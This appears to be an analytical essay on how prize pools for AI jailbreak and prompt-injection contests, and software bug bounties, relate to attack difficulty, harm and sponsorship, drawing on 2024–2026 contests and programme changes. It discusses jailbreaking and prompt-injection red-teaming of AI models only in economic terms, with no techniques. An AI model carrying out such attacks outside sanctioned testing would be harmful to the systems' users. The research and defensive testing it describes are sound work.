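Organisers of large contests usually want a broad record of how models fail more than they want any single attack. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, values such contests as a way to assess how secure AI systems are against attackers. Gray Swan (2025) gave the AI companies that co-sponsored its agent contest the full set of attacks, which they can use to test later models. For this purpose, thousands of moderately difficult successful attacks may be more useful than one very difficult one.

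If a pool of *P* dollars attracts *A* attempts and a share *s* of them succeed, the average payment per success is

*P* / (*A* × *s*)

Only *s* is directly related to difficulty. The organiser and sponsors choose *P*, while *A* depends on how many people take part and how long they keep trying.

Two of Gray Swan's contests show how much this matters:

| | Agent contest, March–April 2025 | Prompt injection contest, late 2025 |
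|---|---|---|
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1,800,000 | 271,588 |
| Successes | About 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Attempts per success | 29 | 31 |
| Pool divided by successes | $2.77 | $4.63 |

The pool in the agent contest was more than four times as large, but the contest paid 40% less per success. The number of attempts per success was almost the same, which suggests that the two contests were about equally hard. The agent contest would seem much harder if judged by the size of its pool, and easier if judged by its payment per success. Attempts per success is also a rough measure, because the contests had different models and tasks, an attempt can take a few seconds or an hour, and the figures for the later contest exclude duplicates.

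Sponsorship explains some of the difference in the pools. An early advertisement, *Gray Swan AI's Biggest AI Jailbreaking Arena Yet!*, listed more than $130,000 in prizes for the agent contest. Gray Swan says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other co-sponsors helped raise the pool to $171,800.

The late 2025 pool was also no larger than the one for Gray Swan's first contest, in September and October 2024. Gray Swan (2024) reports that 631 people made 100,000 attempts on 25 models in that contest, for $40,000 in prizes. Fredrikson told Kahn that clever contestants could usually jailbreak even the better-protected models within about a day at that time. He thinks AI companies have since made their models substantially more robust. If he is right, the task became harder while the pool stayed the same.

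An average also hides large differences between individual payments. Each of the five leaders in the agent contest had 924 successes, which was probably the maximum, since 44 target behaviours on 21 models make 924. But their total prizes ranged from $3,659 to $9,262, or about $4 to $10 per success. The person in fourth place earned the most. Part of the difference came from speed, which decided the ranking, and part from bonuses for the first person to break a model.

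Most contestants won nothing, and the 161 who won money received an average of about $1,070 each. Gray Swan set a minimum payment of $100 and carried smaller earnings over to later competitions, so someone with twenty successes worth $1 each would have had to wait to be paid.

In the pots that paid for each success, every success also earned the same share, however well protected the model was. Contestants needed about 68 attempts per success against the most robust model, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about 15 against the least robust, Llama 3.3 70B. A contestant interested only in that money would have done better to start with the weaker models, although the leaderboards and bonuses gave people a reason to attack the others too.

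The $2.77 per success also averages difficult discoveries together with easy copies, so it isn't the cost of a first success. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* finds that many attacks worked on several models and tasks with only small changes. If someone spends ten hours finding an attack and two more hours adapting it to 99 other targets, the average is about seven minutes per success, even though the first took ten hours.

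OpenAI's contest for gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download, had a much larger prize pool and divided it differently. According to Turkmenportal (2025), each team of up to five people had 21 days to submit one entry, and ten winners would receive $50,000 each, for a total of $500,000. The challenge attracted more than 5,900 participants, and *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), from the German research centre MCML, reports over 600 ranked entries.

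If we count only the winning entries as successes, the payment per success was $50,000, about 18,000 times the figure for Gray Swan's agent contest. That ratio doesn't measure how hard gpt-oss-20b was to break. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the model could run on an ordinary laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, so contestants could try as often as they liked on their own computers.

The hard part was impressing the judges more than hundreds of other teams did. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025) describes the aim as finding "novel" vulnerabilities. A team could break the model in an afternoon and still win nothing if the vulnerability was already known. With ten prizes for about 600 entries, the average entry was worth roughly $830, enough to pay for about eight hours of work in total across the team at $100 an hour.

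Gray Swan's largest contest so far, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, began in October 2026 with a prize pool of $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls it the largest AI red-teaming challenge to date, although OpenAI's prize pool for gpt-oss-20b was bigger. Reflection AI said it sponsored the contest to support the safety ecosystem and to improve future models and safeguards, and neither reason indicates how hard the task is.

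The prize pool is seven and a half times as large as the one in late 2025. More robust models may be one reason, and the shortage of skilled contestants that Fredrikson describes may be another. The payment per success could still rise or fall, since it would be almost $35 with 8,648 successes, as in the earlier contest, but $3 with 100,000.

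## Top prizes, publicity and typical payments

An organiser with a fixed prize pool knows roughly what it will spend, but one that offers a very large single prize may never have to pay it. The live hacking contest Pwn2Own offered $1 million in October 2025 for one kind of attack on WhatsApp. Nobody won it, and the largest award at the event was $100,000.

### What an unlikely prize costs

If an organiser offers $1 million for an attack and thinks there is a 1% chance that anyone will claim it, the expected cost is 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. The offer attracts headlines and people who would ignore a $10,000 prize. The offer may also match a rival's or steer searchers towards the target the organiser cares about most. A large company can treat the prize as a $10,000 expense, but a small organiser has to be able to pay the full $1 million if someone claims it.

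The chance of a claim also depends on the size of the prize. If raising the prize from $300,000 to $1 million increases the chance from 1% to 3%, the expected cost rises tenfold, from $3,000 to $30,000, which is still cheap for a serious flaw in a product with billions of users.

A big prize can also signal confidence, because it costs more to offer if the product is weak. At a 50% chance of a claim, the same $1 million prize has an expected cost of $500,000. HotHardware's *WhatsApp Hacker Challenge Could Net You A Cool $1 Million* (2025) commented on the WhatsApp prize that Meta, which owns WhatsApp, must be feeling very confident. But a company can be wrong about its own product, and it may be happy to pay for a flaw that would otherwise cost it far more.

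A 0.1% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $10,000 are both worth $1,000 on average, so they count the same in the entry condition, but many people prefer the first. In a passage that SiliconANGLE quotes, *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, by Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, compares bounties to lotteries, where a larger top prize makes people willing to accept a lower expected return. The study counted 501 Chrome bounties that cost about $580,000 in total, an average of less than $1,200 each, at a time when Mozilla paid a flat $3,000 for a flaw in Firefox. If the lottery comparison is right, a large maximum prize attracts more work than its expected value justifies.

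### A million dollars for WhatsApp

The Zero Day Initiative, part of the security company Trend Micro, runs the Pwn2Own contest and reports the flaws found there to the products' makers. In 2024 it offered $300,000 for a zero-click attack on WhatsApp, one that runs the attacker's code on a phone without the victim doing anything. No one attempted it. The following year Meta co-sponsored the contest, and the prize rose to $1 million.

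In *Pwn2Own Returns to Ireland with a One Million Dollar WhatsApp Target*, Childs (2025) cited the lack of entries, WhatsApp's three billion users and Meta's support. These stated reasons for the organiser's prize had little to do with confidence. "Perhaps a number with two commas will provide the needed motivation," he wrote.

A researcher from Team Z3 registered for the $1 million prize, then withdrew because the team didn't feel its work was ready to show in public. SecurityWeek (2025) reports that the flaws the team disclosed turned out to be low-risk. The organiser had advertised "up to $2,000,000" in prizes and paid a little over $1 million for 73 flaws. None of that money was for the attack that carried the $1 million prize.

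In 2026 the zero-click prize fell back to $300,000, and the prize for an attack that needs one click from the victim fell from $500,000 to $200,000. In *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026*, Childs (2026) gave no reason for the cuts. He still mentioned the three billion users, and wrote that the contest had come close to a working exploit.

A change in who was paying is a more likely explanation for the 70% fall in the WhatsApp prize than an equally large fall in the difficulty or harm of an attack within a year, since the 2026 announcement doesn't mention Meta as a sponsor. Sponsors do affect other Pwn2Own prizes. For the Berlin contest in May 2026, Childs (2026) explained in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* that co-sponsorship by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had allowed a higher reward of $100,000 for flaws in Firecracker, a system for running small virtual machines.

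The Zero Day Initiative has its own reasons to want publicity for Pwn2Own. Gibson (2026), in *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own*, writes that the contest deliberately uses familiar devices, because watching someone take over an ordinary phone shows people a process they rarely see. The contest also promotes the parent company's security products, which protect customers against the flaws contestants find before the manufacturers have fixed them.

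Contestants do sometimes win the top prizes. At the end of Pwn2Own Ireland in October 2026, a Japanese team, Ikotas Labs, won $300,000, the joint largest prize, for a remote attack on Google's Pixel 10 phone. A second team, Xint, received $150,000 for a remote attack that relied partly on a bug someone else had already found. Jungco (2026), in *Pixel 10 Hacked 3 Times at Pwn2Own Ireland Despite Patches*, reports that three teams succeeded.

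### Apple doubles its top reward

Apple announced in October 2025 that it would double its top reward to $2 million. The reward is for an exploit chain that can do what mercenary spyware does. Attacks with such spyware are expensive, have historically been linked to governments, and target a few selected people. Bonuses for finding flaws in test versions of the software and for bypassing Lockdown Mode, an optional setting with extra protection, can take the total above $5 million.

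Apple gives difficulty as one reason for its top prize. It says new defences have made working exploits "much more challenging and time-consuming" to develop, and it wants to encourage advanced research despite this. *Apple announces $2M bug bounty for security exploits* (Ngo, 2025) quotes Ivan Krstić, who runs Apple's security engineering, on paying millions for "the hardest categories, the hardest problems". Apple links its maximum to difficulty more directly than OpenAI or Anthropic did when they raised their prizes for jailbreaks.

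Apple also wanted to steer researchers towards complete exploit chains, so it pays proportionally less for single flaws. It reserved the top rewards for attacks that resemble real ones and advertised the $2 million prize as unprecedented in the industry. The Stack sees the prize as an attempt to win sellers away from exploit brokers, though Apple's announcement doesn't mention them. One broker had posted prices of $5 million or more for iPhone attacks.

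The maxima rose by very different amounts:

| Attack | Old maximum | New maximum | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote, with no action by the victim | $1 million | $2 million | 2 times |
| Remote, with one click by the victim | $250,000 | $1 million | 4 times |
| Wireless, from close by | $250,000 | $1 million | 4 times |
| With a locked device in hand | $250,000 | $500,000 | 2 times |
| From inside an app, past the system's main protections | $150,000 | $500,000 | 3.3 times |

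If these prizes measured difficulty alone, a one-click attack would have gone from a quarter as hard as a zero-click attack to half as hard. Apple's new defences may have made some attacks harder than others, but Apple says it raised the prizes for remote attacks more because real attackers use them. It gives a different reason for the wireless row. Apple says it has never seen a real zero-click attack carried out purely over a short-range wireless connection, but it wants to protect users against even the most sophisticated threats.

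Apple seems to have rarely, if ever, paid its old maximum of $1 million. The announcement mentions several $500,000 awards but none of $1 million. Since 2020, Apple has paid more than $35 million to over 800 researchers, an average of about $44,000 each.

### What people typically earn

Google paid $17.1 million to 747 researchers in 2025, according to heise online's *Google* (2026), or an average of about $22,900 each. One of them earned $811,000, about 35 times the average. Google's review of the year doesn't include the median per researcher, which is almost certainly well below $22,900.

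A few large awards can raise an average a lot. Suppose a company pays 90 researchers $5,000 each, nine researchers $50,000 each and one researcher $800,000. The total is $1.7 million and the mean is $17,000, but the median is $5,000. Without the top earner, the mean drops to about $9,100. Nobody in this example earned $17,000, and a newcomer who expected to earn that much would probably be disappointed.

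Prizes on offer can be just as lopsided. The Zero Day Initiative's rules for October 2026 list 24 cash prizes totaling $1,825,000, with a mean of about $76,000 and a median of $40,000. The four largest, two for phones and two for WhatsApp, make up 60% of the total.

The payments were uneven too. The contest paid $1,262,000 for 98 flaws, an average of about $12,900 each, but 44% of the money went to exploits of a single phone (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*). Later winners also earn less than the posted prize, because only the first success against a target gets the full sum. Interrupt Labs, for example, received $5,000 for taking over a Lexmark printer that had a posted prize of $20,000.

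Averages per award also leave out people who earned nothing. In Google's bounty for open-source software in 2025, 62 of 192 reports earned a reward. The average was about $5,300 per rewarded report but $1,700 per report submitted.

A few big winners don't inflate every average. Mozilla mostly paid modest sums for Firefox flaws, averaging $2,775 across 348 bugs from 2017 to 2019, but its *Firefox’s Bug Bounty in 2019 and into the Future* (2020) reports that the most common payment was a different amount.

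A company's maximum prize can also be far above anything it pays in a given year. Google raised its top Chrome reward to $250,000 in 2024, when the largest payment was $100,115, but it paid the full $250,000 the following year.

### Jokes and round numbers

Some prizes are chosen more for how the number looks than by any calculation. Google's old top reward, $31,337, was one of its plays on "elite", and its replacement, $101,010, can be read as 42 in binary. Google presumably wanted to go from about $30,000 to about $100,000 and then picked amusing digits. A reader can reasonably conclude that the company valued these flaws much more than before, but shouldn't read anything into the last few thousand dollars.

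Round prize amounts obscure differences in difficulty just as much. The 24 prizes at Pwn2Own use only eight amounts. A hub for smart lights, an Oracle database and two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each carried a prize of $40,000. All three printers were worth $20,000, as were a glucose sensor, a blood pressure monitor and a smart ring. The organiser probably sorted the targets into a few broad price bands, since those in each group are very unlikely to be equally hard to break into.

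Childs' "two commas" are also symbolic. A $950,000 prize would have been worth nearly as much to the winner, but the contest would not have been a million-dollar one.

### Whether the largest prizes mark the hardest targets

Large prizes often go with strong defences, and nobody offers $2 million for breaking into an ordinary printer. Apple estimates that the spyware chains it wants reported cost millions of dollars to develop, so a reward of that size is at least on the right scale.

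At Pwn2Own in 2026, a remote attack on a Pixel 10 was worth $300,000, six times as much as one on a Samsung Galaxy S26. Both phones run Android and hold the same kinds of personal data, so a difference in harm explains little of the gap. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (2026) lists three remote attempts on the Galaxy for the first day and only one on the Pixel, despite the larger prize. This suggests that working attacks on the Pixel were scarcer and probably harder to develop, but it isn't evidence that they took six times as much work.

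Ranking tasks by difficulty is also fairly safe when one task includes another. A WhatsApp attack that needs no click has to do everything a one-click attack does, but without the victim's help. It should be at least as hard, and it carries the larger prize. But the tasks alone imply that order, so the prizes add little evidence.

The ranking is much less reliable between different kinds of target. Apple says nobody has ever shown it a complete bypass of Gatekeeper, which screens apps on Mac computers, or broad unauthorised access to iCloud, its online storage service. It offers $100,000 for the first and $1 million for the second. Without a success in either category, Apple has little evidence that iCloud is ten times as hard to break into, but exposing many people's private files would obviously do more harm. In 2025, nobody entered Pwn2Own's new category for attacks through a phone's USB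 port, yet the 2026 prize for such an attack on a Pixel was a quarter of the prize for a remote one. An attacker who needs the phone in hand can threaten far fewer people.

Comparisons between organisers are even weaker. Pwn2Own offered $300,000 for a remote attack on an iPhone 17, either through the browser or over a wireless connection. Apple offers up to $300,000 for a browser attack that escapes the sandbox (the barrier around the browser's code) and up to $1 million for a wireless attack from close by. Apple could therefore pay a researcher more than three times as much as Pwn2Own for much the same work on a wireless attack against the same phone.

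## Revising rewards when flaws become easier to find

Prizes for different targets are hard to compare because the targets differ in harm, fame and sponsorship as well as difficulty. A better way to test whether rewards track difficulty is to follow one programme as its flaws become easier to find. In 2026 AI tools made many software flaws much easier to find. If rewards track difficulty, companies should have paid less for those flaws, and the same or more for flaws that are still hard to find with AI.

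If rewards depend only on harm, they shouldn't have fallen. A flaw in a widely used browser is equally dangerous whether an AI agent finds it overnight or a person finds it after a month of work.

### Google's changes of April 2026

In April 2026 Google revised its bounties for Chrome and Android. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that the base reward became $500 for a Chrome memory safety flaw, which lets attackers read or change memory they should not have access to. Google multiplies this sum if the flaw is easy to reach or exploit, but researchers pointed out that some rewards were still ten times smaller than before. After a surge in AI-driven submissions, Google also began to phase out bonuses it had introduced a year earlier for more complete attacks.

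The reward for a full exploit chain against Chrome stayed at up to $250,000, with a bonus of the same size for getting past MiraclePtr, one of the browser's memory defences. On Android, the largest rewards went up:

| Attack | Old maximum | New maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-click attack on a Pixel phone's Titan M security chip that survives a restart | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| The same attack without surviving a restart | $500,000 | $750,000 |
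| Extracting data from the secure element, a protected chip | $250,000 | $375,000 |

All three rewards rose by exactly 50%. Google probably chose one percentage for the whole group, because separate estimates of how much harder each attack had become are unlikely to have matched.

The overall pattern fits difficulty-based pricing. Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M* describes the revised programme as aimed at types of flaw that automated tools struggle to detect. But SecurityWeek reports that Google also wanted to focus on flaws with the greatest impact on users. Taking over a phone's security chip is both very hard and very harmful, so we can't tell from the Android increases which consideration mattered more.

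The Chrome cuts are more informative, because Chrome flaws didn't suddenly become less dangerous. Google's explanation was partly about reports. It said AI had made it "effortless to produce lengthy, detailed write-ups", while its own tools could now explain a bug and suggest a fix. It therefore wanted short reports with a reproducer, which is a file or program that triggers the bug. Google's web bounty had paid a bonus for root cause analysis and proposed fixes, so part of the Chrome cut can be seen as Google no longer paying for work it could do itself. (The Android programme went the other way and strongly encouraged people to include patches.)

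SecurityWeek reports that Google expected its total bounty payments in 2026 to exceed the record $17.1 million of 2025. In a statement quoted in Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, Google acknowledged that a single report might earn less but said it would keep prioritising the total. If the average payment halved, a higher total would require more than twice as many rewarded findings. Google seems to have expected many more valid reports, which makes sense if flaws had become easier to find.

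### What Chrome flaws earned before and after

Google publishes the rewards for individual Chrome flaws when it releases the fixes. In March 2026 it paid $7,000 for a high-severity memory flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *Chrome 146 Update Patches High-Severity Vulnerabilities*. It also paid $25,000 for a critical flaw in Chrome's graphics code reported on March 27 (Google, 2026).

Rewards were much smaller for flaws reported after the cut. In September, Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) listed $2,500 for a critical graphics flaw reported on August 8 and $500 for a high-severity flaw reported on July 30. These were a tenth and a fourteenth, respectively, of the March rewards for flaws of the same severity.

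Four payments are too few to establish an average, and flaws with the same severity rating can differ in how exploitable they are. The same September update listed $2,500 for another high-severity flaw, the same amount as for the critical one. But the drop matches researchers' earlier complaints, and the harm from such flaws can't have changed enough in a few months to explain it.

### The partial reversal in October

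On October 13, 2026, Google raised the base reward for memory corruption in Chrome from $500 to $2,000. Gangwar (2026), in *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*, and Antipov (2026), in *Google передумала экономить на хакерах. Награды за дыры Chrome выросли вчетверо*, an article from a Russian security site, give the main rates:

| Finding | Reward |
|---|---|
| Base rate for memory corruption | $2,000 |
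| Faulty read or crash in the browser, graphics or network process | Up to $4,000 |
| Logic bug in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine | $4,000 |
| Flaw in the sandbox around V8 | $5,000 |
| Faulty write in the renderer, the process that displays web pages | Up to $8,000 |
| Faulty write in the browser, graphics or network process | Up to $10,000 |
| The same, if a web page can control what is written | Up to $20,000 |
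| Escape from the browser's sandbox without memory corruption | Up to $20,000 |

The step from $10,000 to $20,000 rewards extra work on a flaw the hunter has already found. A faulty write may be just as dangerous before anyone proves that a web page can control it, but the proof takes skill and helps Google judge how urgent the fix is.

Google also brought back a $2,000 bonus for people who build new fuzzers, which are tools that feed a program malformed input until something breaks. It added a flat $2,000 reward for medium-severity flaws unrelated to memory, if the report includes a fix or directly helps with one. Gangwar says the new categories are meant to encourage research beyond critical memory flaws. Antipov thinks Google is trying to encourage complex research without lowering its standard for reports, and notes that the new rewards are still lower than they were before April.

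Chrome's memory flaws probably didn't become four times as hard to find in less than six months while AI models were improving. They may have become somewhat harder to find. Google's July post *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes using AI to find and fix hundreds of security bugs, and the flaws that remained were presumably the ones Google's tools had missed.

A simpler explanation is that the April cut went too far. Someone who values an hour at $100 won't spend ten hours on a flaw worth $500, even if success is certain. The most skilled hunters were probably the quickest to leave, since *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* found that price affects the supply of exceptionally good reports much more than the supply of ordinary ones. Google hasn't published figures on how many people stopped reporting Chrome flaws, so this remains a guess.

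Google applied the October rates to reports submitted after April 30 that were still waiting for a decision. Suppose two hunters each reported a basic memory flaw on the same day in July, after the same amount of work. If Google decided on one report in September and the other in late October, the first hunter would get $500 and the second $2,000. The increase came too late to affect how hard anyone worked in July, although it may have persuaded some hunters to stay.

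### A $250,000 prize for six days of work

The top Chrome reward didn't change in April, but winning it became much easier. XBOW, a company that sells AI security testing, built a full exploit chain for Chrome between August 2 and August 7, 2026, and Google awarded it $250,000. Dolan-Gavitt (2026) writes in *Zero to Calc in Six Days* that this was the first full-chain award of that size under the April rules.

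XBOW split the job into narrower tasks and ran them in parallel. AI agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol searched the source code, tested ideas and built parts of the attack. XBOW's researchers chose the targets, questioned the results, redirected the agents and decided which parts to combine. The company estimates that the AI use cost about $40,000. It says that before large language models, the same job would have taken a team of four about six to nine months.

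At 160 working hours a month, the older method takes between 4 × 6 × 160 = 3,840 hours and 4 × 9 × 160 = 5,760 hours. At $100 an hour, that costs $384,000 to $576,000.

The $40,000 doesn't include staff time, which Dolan-Gavitt doesn't report. If four researchers each worked ten hours a day for the six days, their 240 hours would add $24,000 at $100 an hour, for a total of $64,000.

| | Before AI | August 2026 |
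|---|---|---|
| Staff hours | 3,840–5,760 | 240 (assumed) |
| Staff cost at $100 an hour | $384,000–$576,000 | $24,000 |
| AI charges | None | $40,000 |
| Total | $384,000–$576,000 | $64,000 |
| Total as a share of the prize | 154–230% | 26% |

On these assumptions, the cost fell by a factor of six to nine, while staff hours fell by a factor of 16 to 24. The drop in difficulty therefore looks much larger when measured in hours than in money.

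Under the entry condition, a team using the older method had no financial reason to try, even if it was certain to succeed. By August 2026, a slightly better than one-in-four chance of winning was enough to justify an attempt. But the first conclusion depends heavily on the wage. At $50 an hour, the older method would have cost $192,000 to $288,000, so a quick team could have made a profit. The newer method would have cost $52,000, still far less than the prize.

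XBOW has a commercial interest in the contrast, and its figure for the older method is an estimate, not a record of an actual project. Six days is also too short a measure of the effort behind a first success. XBOW's first submission took two months, and the company presumably learned from it. If four people worked full time on that submission, they put in another 1,280 hours, worth $128,000. This raises the total to $192,000 before any AI charges for those two months. The whole effort may have cost nearly as much as the prize, and only someone with XBOW's experience could expect to build the next chain for $64,000.

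The maximum had stayed at $250,000 since 2024, while the cost of a full chain fell severalfold. Google may not have known in April how quickly a team with AI could build one, since XBOW used a model that came out later. Google may also have been willing to pay for such a dangerous attack, however little work it took.

The reward gets expensive if many teams can earn it. Ten full chains would cost Google $2.5 million at the maximum rate, about 15% of what it paid for all flaws in 2025. Fixing the flaws in each chain should make the next one harder to build. But if AI improves faster than Chrome's defences, Google will have a reason to lower this reward too.

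### Three reasons to pay less

A company might cut its rewards because flaws have become easier to find, because checking reports has become more expensive, or because its own AI is finding the flaws first. All three happened at about the same time, so a cut alone doesn't show which of them caused it.

The most that a company should pay for a valid report is roughly

*V*(1 − *s*) − *t*/*v*

where *V* is what the company gains by learning of a flaw it would otherwise have missed, *s* the chance that its own tools would have found the flaw in time, *t* the cost of checking one report and *v* the share of reports that are valid. The last term is there because the company has to check 1/*v* reports on average to get one valid one.

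Suppose *V* is $5,000, the company has no tools of its own, a check costs $100 and half of the reports are valid. Checking then costs $200 per valid report, so the company can afford to pay up to $4,800. If AI-written reports cut the valid share to 5%, checking costs $2,000 per valid report and the limit drops to $3,000. If the company's own tools would also have found half of the flaws in time, the limit drops to $2,500 − $2,000 = $500. The limit has fallen by about 90%, although outsiders need as many hours as before to find a flaw.

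When flaws become easier to find, hunters will accept lower rewards. If a flaw used to take 40 hours to find, a hunter whose time is worth $100 an hour needed at least $4,000. If it now takes three hours and $100 of AI use, $400 is enough. A company that has no trouble triaging reports and no tools of its own for finding flaws could cut its reward by 90% and still attract the same hunter.

The company's own AI complicates the test most, because it can lower the reward while making the task harder. If Google's tools remove every flaw that a skilled person could find in ten hours, outsiders have to look for flaws that take longer to find. More of their reports also duplicate flaws that are already known, which lowers their chance of payment.

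Google's Chrome updates are good evidence of this. According to SecurityWeek, Google itself found 12 of the 14 critical flaws fixed in a Chrome 148 update. Outsiders also earned rewards for few of the critical flaws in later updates. On October 20, Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) credited six critical flaws to Google, OpenAI's Codex Security and a researcher at Anthropic, who had help from Claude with at least one of them, and none of the six carried a reward. AI companies are therefore giving Google some reports that it might otherwise have paid for.

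That update contained 353 security fixes. In all of 2024, Google counted 337 valid, unique reports for Chrome from outside researchers. The comparison is rough because the fixes include flaws that Google found itself, but it suggests that the number of flaws being found has grown quickly. Google may also have spent much more on searching, so the comparison can't show how much of the growth is due to flaws becoming easier to find.

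### Why a lower reward is a poor filter

Cutting rewards does little to stop worthless reports. Suppose someone uses AI to write reports at a cost of $1 each, without checking them. At a reward of $7,000, this is profitable if more than one report in 7,000 earns the reward. At $500, more than one in 500 must earn it, which is still very easy to achieve. But a careful hunter who spends 20 hours on each valid flaw, at $100 an hour, needs $2,000 per flaw and will leave once the reward drops below that.

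A company whose main problem is triage therefore has more to gain from demanding proof or restricting who can report. A reproducer helps because staff, or a program, can run it to check whether the bug is real, which lowers *t* and raises *v* in the formula. Google demanded reproducers for Chrome when it cut the rewards, which suggests it was dealing with more than one of the three causes.

Google's bounty for open-source software, which had paid for flaws in projects such as Go and Flutter since 2022, is a clearer case of a triage problem. Rudra (2026), in *Google Has Shut Down Part of its Open Source Bounty Program*, reports that in March 2026 Google's engineers complained that AI-generated reports were flooding the programme. Some contained invented information, while others described real coding errors with little or no effect on security. Google began to require that people reporting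 memory flaws in its two top tiers of projects either reproduce the bug with an existing fuzzing setup or point to a fix the project had already accepted.

In April Google stopped paying for flaws in the code of its standard and low-priority projects. On October 1 it stopped accepting reports of such flaws for any project. Google's stated reason was a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (quoted in Martin, *Google stopped paying for tails*, 2026). TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026) adds that the company's staff couldn't keep up.

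If most of the reports are invalid, cheaper discovery is at best a partial explanation for the freeze. AI had made it cheaper to write a report, which is different from making it cheaper to find a flaw. (Rudra noticed that one of Google's pages still advertised up to $7,500 for such flaws a week after the freeze, when nobody could earn it.)

Google kept paying $500 to $31,337 for supply chain flaws, which affect how software is built and delivered. It also pointed people to a separate programme that pays $100 to $15,000 for patches that stay in a project for a month without being reverted. This condition leaves much of the checking to the project's maintainers. Martin argues that reports have become a commodity, and that the valuable work is now confirming and repairing flaws. He works for Xint, which sells security products, but Google's changes fit his description fairly well.

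Google plans to give an update on the open-source bounty in early 2027. Other programmes have also stopped. The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws in widely used open-source software, paused new reports because of an influx of AI-assisted research, according to SecurityWeek. Rudra notes that curl, a popular data transfer tool, ended its bounty because its security team could no longer cope with worthless AI-written reports.

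GitHub chose to separate researchers by their record. Hale links its split into public and invitation-only schemes to a flood of AI-generated reports. The cost of triage can help explain why the invited group earns more. Suppose half of the invited researchers' reports are valid, compared with 5% of the public's. If each report costs $100 to check, GitHub spends $200 on checking per valid report from the invited group and $2,000 per valid report from the public. It can then pay the invited group $1,800 more per flaw at the same total cost. Such a gap reflects how far GitHub trusts each group, rather than how hard the flaws are to find.

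Mozilla changed its rules in March 2026, before Google cut its Chrome rewards. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) raises the standard for the quality and novelty of Firefox reports and directs rewards towards the highest-impact work. Mozilla tried to avoid changing the reporting process for experienced researchers. One reason it gave for the new focus was that browser security had improved, so in its view the most serious attacks were getting harder even as AI made other flaws easier to find.

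### OpenAI pays more

OpenAI, by contrast, raised the maximum reward in its bounty for conventional security flaws, which is separate from its Safety Bug Bounty. It announced the change in *Security on the Path to AGI* (March 2025), and ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* reports that the maximum rose from $20,000 to $100,000. OpenAI explained the increase as a commitment to rewarding meaningful research, and didn't mention how hard its systems were to attack.

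The maximum reward was a poor guide to what a serious finding could earn. In September 2026, a startup called Hacktron received $6,500 for reporting flaws that had let it compromise OpenAI employees' accounts and reach an internal code repository. *Cybersecurity Startup Uses Claude AI to Hack OpenAI, Earns $6,500 Bug Bounty* (Waqas, 2026) reports that Hacktron had help from Anthropic's Claude. *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (Kanchwala, 2026) names three researchers and puts their spending on AI at under $3,000.

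That left a little over $3,500 for the researchers' time. At $100 an hour, that would pay for about 35 hours, or roughly 12 hours each. If they worked longer, the bounty alone didn't cover their time. But Hacktron sells security services, and news stories about breaking into OpenAI may well have been worth more to it than $6,500.

The payment was 6.5% of OpenAI's advertised maximum, which seems low for access to internal code. OpenAI may have judged that a real attacker couldn't have done much with the access, or its ordinary rewards may have been low. The case doesn't show that the flaws were easy to find. XBOW's prize was more than six times its AI bill, while Hacktron's was a little more than twice its own, so the two prizes suggest quite different values for AI-assisted work.

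About six weeks later, at the start of November, OpenAI raised its rewards again. Pogorelec reports that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. The maximum for an exceptional critical flaw stayed at $100,000, although bonuses can add as much as $72,000.

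In April, Google had cut its ordinary Chrome rewards, left the top Chrome reward unchanged and raised the largest Android rewards. OpenAI raised its ordinary rewards and left its top base reward unchanged. Bug hunters had much the same AI tools for both companies' programs, so easier discovery alone can't explain why Google cut its ordinary Chrome rewards while OpenAI raised its ordinary rewards.

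The companies' own use of AI cannot explain their reward changes either. OpenAI's engineers use its models to find flaws and test fixes, in an effort called Defense Factory. On November 2 OpenAI also announced plans for an internal security sprint with an outside firm, Cathedral, whose researchers would use OpenAI's models to test the company's defences. If using AI internally always made outside reports less valuable, OpenAI would have had a reason to pay less for them.

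Growing worry about AI-driven attacks may explain OpenAI's increase, a connection Hale (2026) makes in *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient*. Criminals can use AI to search for flaws too, which makes it more urgent for a company to hear about each one. Suppose a flaw would cost the company $1 million if criminals found it first. If the chance of that rises from 2% to 10%, a report that prevents it is worth $100,000 instead of $20,000. Easier discovery can therefore push a reward down, by lowering what hunters need to be paid, or up, by raising the company's expected loss.

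OpenAI also took steps to avoid paying for poor reports. It multiplies the base reward for high-quality reports, and a reliable demonstration of the flaw helps its engineers develop a fix. Like GitHub, OpenAI pays some people more than others for the same flaw, through a five-level loyalty scheme with larger bonuses at higher levels. It also set aside bonuses for short campaigns to test new features, which few people have searched for flaws yet.

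The two companies also started from different levels. Before April, a researcher could earn $25,000 for a critical Chrome flaw, far more than OpenAI paid Hacktron. By November, Google offered up to $20,000 for the most serious memory flaws in Chrome without a full exploit chain, and OpenAI offered up to $30,000 for critical flaws in ChatGPT. Google may have found that it was paying more than it needed to, and OpenAI that it was paying too little to compete for good researchers. This explanation is tentative because the products are so different, but GitHub has said that it compares its rewards with those of its peers.

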